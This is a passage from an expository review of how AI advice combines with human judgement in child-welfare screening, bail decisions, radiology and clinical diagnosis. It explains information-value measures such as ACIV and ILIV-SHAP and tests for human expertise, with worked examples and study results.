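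The notes support this reading only in part. The list of time words includes "past" and "history", so some of the increase may reflect more talk about the records that the score summarised. The result for family structure was only marginally significant (p = 0.059). The notes record what teams discussed, which may differ from what they looked up.

The teams were deciding whether to gather more information, because an investigation sends someone to visit the family. The score changed which children they chose to investigate, but not how many, and they did not order more investigations for children with high scores. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they investigated when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. When teams had the score, the children they chose not to investigate also went on to have somewhat less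 hospital care of the kinds associated with maltreatment. Both results suggest that the teams with the score were better at finding the children who needed a visit.

Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records. Injury admissions fell by 21% (p = 0.068), and a combined index of six outcomes fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The reduction was almost entirely among complex cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes. These results show that decisions improved, but not whether attention to new evidence was the reason. They could not rule out that seeing a score, whatever its value, simply reminded workers of the family's history.

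The trial fits the theory of complements fairly well. The algorithm seems to have made the evidence it lacked more useful. The workers had that evidence, and having to discuss each family and reach a unanimous decision gave them an occasion to use it. If the algorithm had instead summarised evidence they already had, they might have stopped looking for more.

### Judges with risk scores

Research on judges mostly measures their final decisions, so it gives only indirect evidence on what they find out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a US city where an algorithm recommended whether to release each defendant. If a judge overrides the algorithm because of something she learned at the hearing, her overrides should turn out better than the algorithm's recommendations. For 90% of judges they turned out worse, and most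 of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the city's judges had the algorithm's conclusion and reports detailing the information it had considered, such as prior arrests and convictions. Knowing the algorithm's inputs helps only someone who has other evidence and weighs it well, and most of these judges apparently either lacked such evidence or weighed it poorly. The results do not show which, or whether having a score led judges to ask fewer questions.

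*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Imai and co-authors, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in which a judge saw a pretrial risk assessment in some cases and not in others. The assessments did not make the judge's cash-bail decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made the decisions worse. This judge therefore seems to have had useful evidence that the algorithm lacked, and the advice neither displaced that evidence nor added enough to it to improve the decisions. Because the trial covered only one judge, its results are compatible with the finding that most judges in another city override algorithmic advice badly.

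Recommendations can also affect judges without informing them. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, and the pattern was consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. For example, a judge might expect less blame for releasing someone who reoffends if the algorithm had recommended release. She would then have less reason to look for evidence that could prevent such a mistake. A risk score alone might convey the same prediction without this effect.

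In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider literature and finds that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that there are large gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond. Small average effects are hard to interpret because a judge who ignores the advice could make as many correct decisions as one who replaces her own evidence with equally good advice.

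### Judging before or after the advice

One way to protect a clinician's evidence is to ask for her judgement before she sees the AI's. The order matters when she chooses what evidence to look for, although it would not change the final probability for an optimal user with fixed evidence. Seeing the AI's judgement first lets her concentrate on the patients or findings where her effort is most useful, as in the rare-disease example. Committing first gives her a reason to examine patients she would have skipped after seeing the AI's verdict, and it leaves a record of her judgement for others.

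*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing it and could then revise their diagnosis.

| Measure | AI shown from the start | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
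| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

Committing to an assessment first partly protected the radiologists from the AI's mistakes, but they also benefited less when it was right. It does not seem to have made them look for longer, although times varied so much that a small study could easily miss a difference. After committing, they changed only 70 of 10,560 assessments, and they revised about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI.

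The study also let radiologists say, for each finding, whether they would want a colleague's opinion. Those who committed first were less likely to want one when they disagreed with the AI. Another opinion is often most useful when there is a disagreement, so asking for an early commitment may protect the evidence a person already has but discourage her from getting more. However, the radiologists only said what they would do, and they wanted a second opinion on only about 1% of findings in either group.

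The trial by Everett and colleagues, in which a synthesis compared the clinician's and the AI's diagnoses, had a similar result. After the required steps, clinicians could ask the AI further questions. Of those who had given their own answers first, 33% asked nothing, compared with 11% of those who saw the AI's answers first. But those who had answered first did revise after seeing the AI's response, and their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The comments on their reasoning and the requirement to confirm or change each answer may explain why they were more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists, although the tasks differed in many other ways.

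Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The difference in overall scores, about 3 points, was not statistically significant. Next steps are often tests, so they affect what a clinician finds out. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all of the clinician's proposed next steps 52% of the time when the AI went second, compared with 24% when it went first. An AI that has seen the clinician's plan may therefore be less likely to suggest a test the clinician hasn't thought of.

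In other experiments, people deferred more when the AI gave its advice first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes one in which this happened with both laypeople and physicians, and the effect was especially strong when physicians saw a language model's explanation before forming their own view. These results concern final judgements and do not show that anyone gathered less evidence. More deference can reduce errors if the AI is more accurate than the person.

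Everett and colleagues gave every clinician a written case that already contained the history, examination and test results, so their trial could not show whether AI advice changes which questions a clinician asks a patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer to showing this, because physicians spoke to a simulated patient that answered only what they asked and gave examination results only on request. Physicians diagnosed better with the AI, but they may have asked better questions or interpreted the same answers better. Counting the relevant facts they obtained with and without the AI would help show which.

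## Measuring what a format adds to human judgment

A hospital choosing between formats would like to know v(F|H) for its own clinicians. It rarely has H, because clinicians don't write down everything they notice. It usually has their decisions, the AI's output for the same patients, and the patients' eventual diagnoses. Guo and colleagues developed a way to use such records to estimate the value of advice.

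### Value beyond the recorded decisions

Their measure treats the human's decision, D, as a signal. The *agent-complementary information value* (ACIV) of a format F is

ACIV(F; D) = R(D,F) − R(D),

where R is the expected payoff to someone who sees the signals in brackets and uses them optimally. This equals v(F|D), the marginal value of the format to someone who knows what the clinician decided but not why.

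The estimate takes four steps:

1. Collect past cases with the advice, the decision the human made without it, and the true state.
2. Train one statistical model to predict the state from the decision alone, and another to predict it from the decision and the advice together.
3. For each case, find the action with the highest expected payoff under each model's probabilities.
4. Subtract the payoff of the first model's action from that of the second, given the true state, and average the difference over all cases.

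Suppose the clinician in the atypical-case example always diagnosed what her finding indicated. The first model would learn from past records to accept her diagnoses, and the second would learn to reverse them for flagged patients. The estimated gain of 0.18 per patient matches v(F|H) because her decision reveals her finding exactly.

R(D) can be much higher than the clinician's own payoff. If she were wrong about every patient, an ideal user of her decisions would reverse them all and always be right. ACIV therefore measures how much information the advice adds to her decisions. It can be low because the advice is uninformative or because she already uses the same information.

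### Value in a single case

ACIV is an average over all the messages a format can give. The *instance-level* version, ILIV, is the value of one message, averaged over the cases in which it appears. An atypical-case flag raises accuracy from 20% to 80% in flagged cases, so its ILIV is 0.6. When no flag appears, the diagnosis doesn't change, so the ILIV is zero. Flags appear in 30% of cases, so the weighted average is again 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

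ILIV also covers false messages. If the AI flagged an ordinary case by mistake, an ideal user who trusted it would reverse a finding that is right 90% of the time, so the message's value would be 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

Guo and colleagues use this in their explanation technique, ILIV-SHAP. Ordinary SHAP, a common feature explanation, adds a model's inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages the changes over every possible order. ILIV-SHAP instead records how much each input changes the prediction's value to someone who already knows the human's decision. When only some inputs have been added, it takes the model's average prediction given those inputs and values that average as a message that may be false.

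Suppose an AI predicts a house price from floor area and a quality rating. A prediction from neither input has no value, one from floor area alone is worth 2 units, one from quality alone is worth 5, and one from both is worth 9. Floor area adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 3. Quality adds 5 if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so its score is 6. The two scores add up to 9, the value of the full prediction.

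These scores show only indirectly which inputs people have missed, because an input affects a score only through the predictions. If a model simply adds up the effects of independent inputs, two inputs that raise the price equally get the same score, even if people already use one and cannot see the other.

### The house-price experiment

Guo and colleagues tested their measures with 421 people who estimated the sale prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each participant priced 12 houses using six features, then revised each estimate after seeing an AI prediction. The researchers relabelled two features (year of remodelling and quality of materials) as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values, so that participants could make little use of them.

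One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four that participants could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's inputs to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.30% and 14.51%. The ACIV was 4.61 percentage points for the six-feature AI and 2.00 for the other. Participants saw the prediction alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and highlights based on ILIV-SHAP. The table shows the reduction in participants' average error in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

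| Display | Six-feature AI | Four-feature AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 (5.50–6.42) | 6.33 (5.90–6.76) |
| With SHAP | 5.88 (5.47–6.28) | 6.22 (5.71–6.72) |
| With SHAP and ILIV-SHAP | 6.94 (6.50–7.38) | 5.31 (4.80–5.83) |
| All displays | 6.24 (5.99–6.50) | 5.96 (5.68–6.24) |

The new explanation helped people use the six-feature AI significantly better than SHAP alone (p = 0.002) or no explanation (p = 0.010). The evidence that ACIV can identify the better AI is weaker. The overall difference of 0.28 points between the AIs was not significant (p = 0.555), and without the new explanation, the AI with the lower ACIV reduced error slightly more. The highlights seem to have made the four-feature AI less helpful.

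Guo and colleagues built complementarity into the task by giving one AI information that people could not interpret. Unlike a clinician who has examined a patient, participants had no evidence that this AI lacked. The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept and call for tests in real workflows where the human or the AI has private information.

They also reanalysed four tasks in which 1,088 people had received AI advice. The AI's ACIV was highest in the art task, at 0.177, and advice also reduced squared error most there, by 0.058. But a higher ACIV did not always accompany a larger reduction in error. The census task had a higher ACIV than the cities task (0.115 against 0.092) but a much smaller reduction (0.014 against 0.034).

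### Chest X-rays and deepfakes

Guo and colleagues compared five image models with radiologists' reports on chest X-rays, using blood tests to determine which patients had heart problems. Every model added at least 20% of the total available information value to the reports, and the reports added value to every model. However, the analysis used only labels that software had extracted from the reports, which marked symptoms as positive, negative or uncertain. A model could therefore seem to add information that was already in the wording of a report.

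The deepfake analysis used data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were genuine. Their unaided judgements contained about 15% of the available information value, and the AI's predictions contained about 65%. After people saw those predictions, their revised judgements contained only about 30%, so even someone who used the revised judgements optimally would get less than half the value of the AI's predictions. Knowing whether a face flickered would have improved human judgements more than the AI's, which suggests that an explanation could point out flickering.

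### What recorded decisions leave out

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), which presents an earlier version of the framework, bases the measure on the assumption that if people use a piece of information, it should eventually show in how their decisions vary. However, a clinician can have evidence that does not change the recorded decision but would matter for another decision or once advice arrives.

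Suppose her examination gives one of four equally common grades, and she diagnoses the disease when it is more likely than not.

| Grade | Probability of disease | Recorded diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | no |
| 2 | 40% | no |
| 3 | 60% | yes |
| 4 | 90% | yes |

Suppose an AI copies the grade from the doctor's notes, so its report has no value to her. An analyst who has only the recorded diagnoses sees that 75% of patients with a "yes" were ill. Consider a treatment with a payoff of 1 for an ill patient and −4 for a healthy one, which is worthwhile only if the probability of illness is above 80%. The analyst could never justify it from the recorded diagnoses alone, but the AI's report identifies the grade 4 patients, 90% of whom are ill. Per 1,000 patients, treating the 250 with grade 4 gains 225 − 100 = 125, so the ACIV is 0.125 although the true marginal value is zero. Under a quadratic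 score, the ACIV would be 0.0225, more than a third of the value of the recorded diagnoses.

If the payoff is diagnostic accuracy, the ACIV is correctly zero, because her diagnoses already make the best use of the grade. This holds more generally. If the recorded decisions are optimal for the payoff under study, then v(D) = v(H). Because D contains no information about the patient or the advice beyond what is in H, v(F,D) can't exceed v(F,H), and therefore

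ACIV(F; D) = v(F,D) − v(H) ≤ v(F,H) − v(H) = v(F|H).

So ACIV can overstate the value of advice only if people decided badly or had a different payoff in mind from the one the analyst uses.

ACIV can still understate a format's value, even when every decision was optimal. If no finding alone justifies treatment, the recorded decision is the same for every patient, and ACIV equals the format's standalone value. In the rare-disease example with a 50% threshold, that value is zero, although the AI flag is worth 39.0 per 100,000 patients to a clinician who has examined them.

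More detailed records reduce both errors. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* uses 314,400 probabilities from 227 radiologists, which contain much more information than yes-or-no diagnoses would. In the example with four grades, the clinician's probability would reveal the grade, so the copying AI would have an ACIV of zero for every payoff. But a probability can hide evidence. In the earlier examples where the disease is present exactly when two markers differ, a clinician who has seen one marker always reports 50%, so the AI's marker would look worthless. To avoid this, the hospital would have to record the clinician's finding itself.

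The hospital also needs decisions that clinicians made before seeing the advice. Once clinicians start following an AI, their decisions reflect much of its information, so the AI will seem to add little.

### Information people have but do not use

Even an exact estimate of v(F|H) would not show whether people benefit from a format. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) distinguishes three quantities. The theoretical benchmark is the best performance anyone could achieve with an explanation. The human-complementary value is the part of the attainable improvement that human decisions do not already capture. The behavioural value is the effect on what people actually do, which may be negative if, for example, they neglect correlation.

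In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to pick out findings from text, and rewarded it when the findings raised the best attainable payoff above what an existing recommendation alone allowed. They then asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw the conversation and a recommendation based on one group of human raters.

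| Additional help | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0–53.9% |
| Findings chosen to add to the recommendation | 60.9% | 56.7–65.1% |
| Direct predictions from another model | 48.2% | 43.8–52.3% |

The direct predictions had the highest theoretical value but did not improve accuracy. The findings came from conversations that participants could already read, so they would have had no value to an ideal reader who knew how such text relates to toxicity. For these participants, a measure based on the existing recommendation was a better guide than one that assumed they had fully used the text.

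### Testing for human expertise

A hospital can also ask whether its clinicians know anything that the AI does not. Comparing their accuracy with the AI's will not answer this, because a person can have useful extra information and still use it badly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that does not require the human to be more accurate than the algorithm.

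The test's null hypothesis is that human decisions contain no information about the outcome beyond what the algorithm's inputs provide. If this is true, swapping the decisions for two patients with identical inputs should not increase errors on average. The researchers pair patients whose inputs are as similar as possible, swap the decisions in each pair with a probability of one half, and recount the errors, repeating this many times. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all the shuffled versions, the humans have probably used information missing from the inputs.

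They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Physicians decided whether to admit each patient, and a standard risk score was based on nine facts about the patient. The physicians admitted 86% of patients and were right in 55% of cases. Admitting only patients who scored above 7 would have been right in 79% of cases, but it would have caught only 73% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the physicians' 99%.

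The physicians passed the test despite their lower accuracy. The test used 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for the nine inputs, so no algorithm using only those inputs could have told the patients in a pair apart. Swapping the physicians' decisions within a pair would have changed the number of errors in only 44 pairs, because both the decisions and the outcomes must differ for a swap to matter. In 42 of those 44, the physicians' actual decisions produced fewer errors than the swapped ones would have, compared with about 22 expected by chance.

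Passing the test shows that human decisions add information in at least some decision problem. It does not show whether human evidence raises or lowers the value of the AI's advice, because two conditionally independent signals can pass the test whether they are complements or substitutes. Failing the test can also be weak evidence that human decisions add no information. The physicians admitted so many patients that few pairs were informative, and if they had admitted everyone, the test could not have detected any expertise.

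### Cases an algorithm cannot tell apart

It is harder to find out which patients benefit from human judgement. Among 2,893 of the bleeding patients, there were 669 groups with identical inputs, most too small to analyse. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use broader groups. They choose a class of algorithms and call a group of cases *indistinguishable* if, for every algorithm in the class, the covariance between its predictions and the outcome within the group is at most a small number, α. If human judgements still track the outcome within the group, they add something that no algorithm in the class provides.

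They then predict the outcome from the human judgement, using a separate straight-line formula for each group. If c is the covariance between the judgement and the outcome in a group, they prove that the formula's average squared error is at least 4c² − 2α lower than that of any algorithm in the class. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill, α is zero, and a physician is right about 70% of the ill patients and 70% of the healthy ones. The best algorithm can only predict 50% for everyone, with an error of 0.25. Predicting from the physician's judgement reduces the error to 0.21. Here c is 0.1, so 4c² equals the improvement of 0.04.

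In one application, radiologists were no better on average than eight leading algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung. But all eight algorithms gave a positive result for the same 148 of 500 X-rays, and radiologists could tell some of the healthy patients in that group from the ill ones. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 healthy patients but missed 17 of the ill ones. Her second opinion therefore added only one correct diagnosis overall, and it is valuable only if a false alarm is at least about as harmful as a missed case.

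Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, returned to the bleeding patients and formed seven groups that simple decision trees could not divide further. Adding the physicians' decisions reduced squared error on new patients from 0.144 to 0.136, but not significantly. A policy that relied on physicians in only one group and automated the other 86% of decisions had clearer effects. It reduced admissions from 77.0% to 53.6% of the patients who did not need them, but admitted only 97.4% of those who did, below the 99% that clinical guidelines call for.

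### Estimation errors and missing outcomes

The models used to estimate ACIV can fit noise, so analysts have to check them on cases outside the training data. They also have to check calibration, because the method chooses actions as though the predicted probabilities were correct. Guo and colleagues prove that, when payoffs are between 0 and 1, poor calibration of the model that uses both signals makes the estimate too low by at most twice that model's average calibration error.

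This margin can be large. Estimates of the standalone value of chest X-ray images from three types of model ranged from 0.076 to 0.108. The models' calibration errors ranged from 0.026 to 0.039, so the guarantee allowed for errors of about 0.05 to 0.08. The guarantee also doesn't cover information that a model misses. A model that gave every patient the average probability of disease would be perfectly calibrated, but the estimated value of any advice would be zero.

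Some records lack the true state for certain decisions. For example, a court cannot observe whether a defendant it jailed would have reoffended if released. As Dyevre explains, jailed defendants may not have the same risk as released ones with the same recorded characteristics, because the judge may have jailed them for something that is not in the record. This is the private information that the analysis is meant to measure. Instead of assuming equal risk, some researchers have used the random assignment of cases to judges who differ in leniency to see what happened when a more lenient judge released similar defendants.

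### Checking many payoffs

An estimate made with one payoff may not apply to another, and hospitals often cannot agree on how bad a missed case is. When there are two states, Guo and colleagues avoid choosing one payoff by testing a range of simple decisions, each with a single threshold.

This works because, with finitely many actions, the convex curve of best expected payoffs is made of straight pieces that meet where the best action changes. The curve is the sum of V-shaped curves, one for each of those points, and a straight line, which does not affect the value of information. The ACIV in any such decision is therefore a weighted sum of ACIVs in single-threshold decisions. If one format has the higher ACIV at every threshold, it is at least as valuable in every decision to someone who knows D.

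The X-ray analysis used thresholds one percentage point apart. Among the image models, Vision Transformer added the most to the radiologists' labels at every threshold, and Inception v3 added the least. A hospital could therefore rank these two models without agreeing on a payoff, but the ranking might change if the hospital had more of the radiologists' information than their labels.

### Why separate accuracy scores are not enough

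All these methods need the human's decision, the AI's advice and the outcome for the same cases. Hospitals often have only separate test results for clinicians and AI. Amin and colleagues warn that such results indicate only the value of each on its own.

Suppose half of 1,000 patients are ill, and the clinician and the AI each give a positive result for 70% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones. Treatment has a payoff of 1 for an ill patient and −9 for a healthy one, so it is worthwhile only when the probability of illness is above 90%. A positive result from either source alone raises that probability to 87.5%, which is too low to justify treatment. The AI's value to the clinician depends on how often both give a positive result for the same patient.

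| Relation between the sources | Both positive, ill | Both positive, healthy | Value of the AI to the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI copies the clinician | 350 | 50 | 0 |
| Conditionally independent | 245 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Same ill patients, no shared false alarms | 350 | 0 | 0.35 |

Describing how two yes-or-no signals relate to each other and to the disease takes seven numbers. Testing each source separately provides five of them: how common the disease is, and how often each source is positive among ill and healthy patients. The other two are how often both sources are positive in each of those groups.

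If the outcomes of the clinician's past cases are unknown, running the AI on them shows how often both give a positive result, but not how many of those patients are ill. A total of 250 fits the independent sources in the table, for which she should treat patients with two positive results. It also fits a case in which 200 of the 250 are ill and the sources share every false alarm. A patient with one positive result would then certainly be ill, while a patient with two would have only an 80% chance of being ill, so she should treat the patients on whom the sources disagree.

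Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a similar problem for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. A decision-maker knows how her estimates relate to the truth and to the AI's estimates, but is unsure how closely the AI's estimates track the truth. If she knew this too, any AI estimate that was not redundant could help her. Without it, she can be sure to benefit from giving the AI some positive weight only if

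γ < δ × (share of the variance in her estimates that is noise).

Here δ is the lowest covariance she considers possible between the AI's estimates and the truth, and γ is the highest possible covariance between the AI's errors and her own. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive δ is enough. If δ is 0.5 and a fifth of the variance in her estimates is noise, γ must be below 0.1. She can tolerate less error correlation when her own estimates are more accurate.

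Byun and Wilder found that human and language-model errors were positively correlated in forecasting and social science data. Asking the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.
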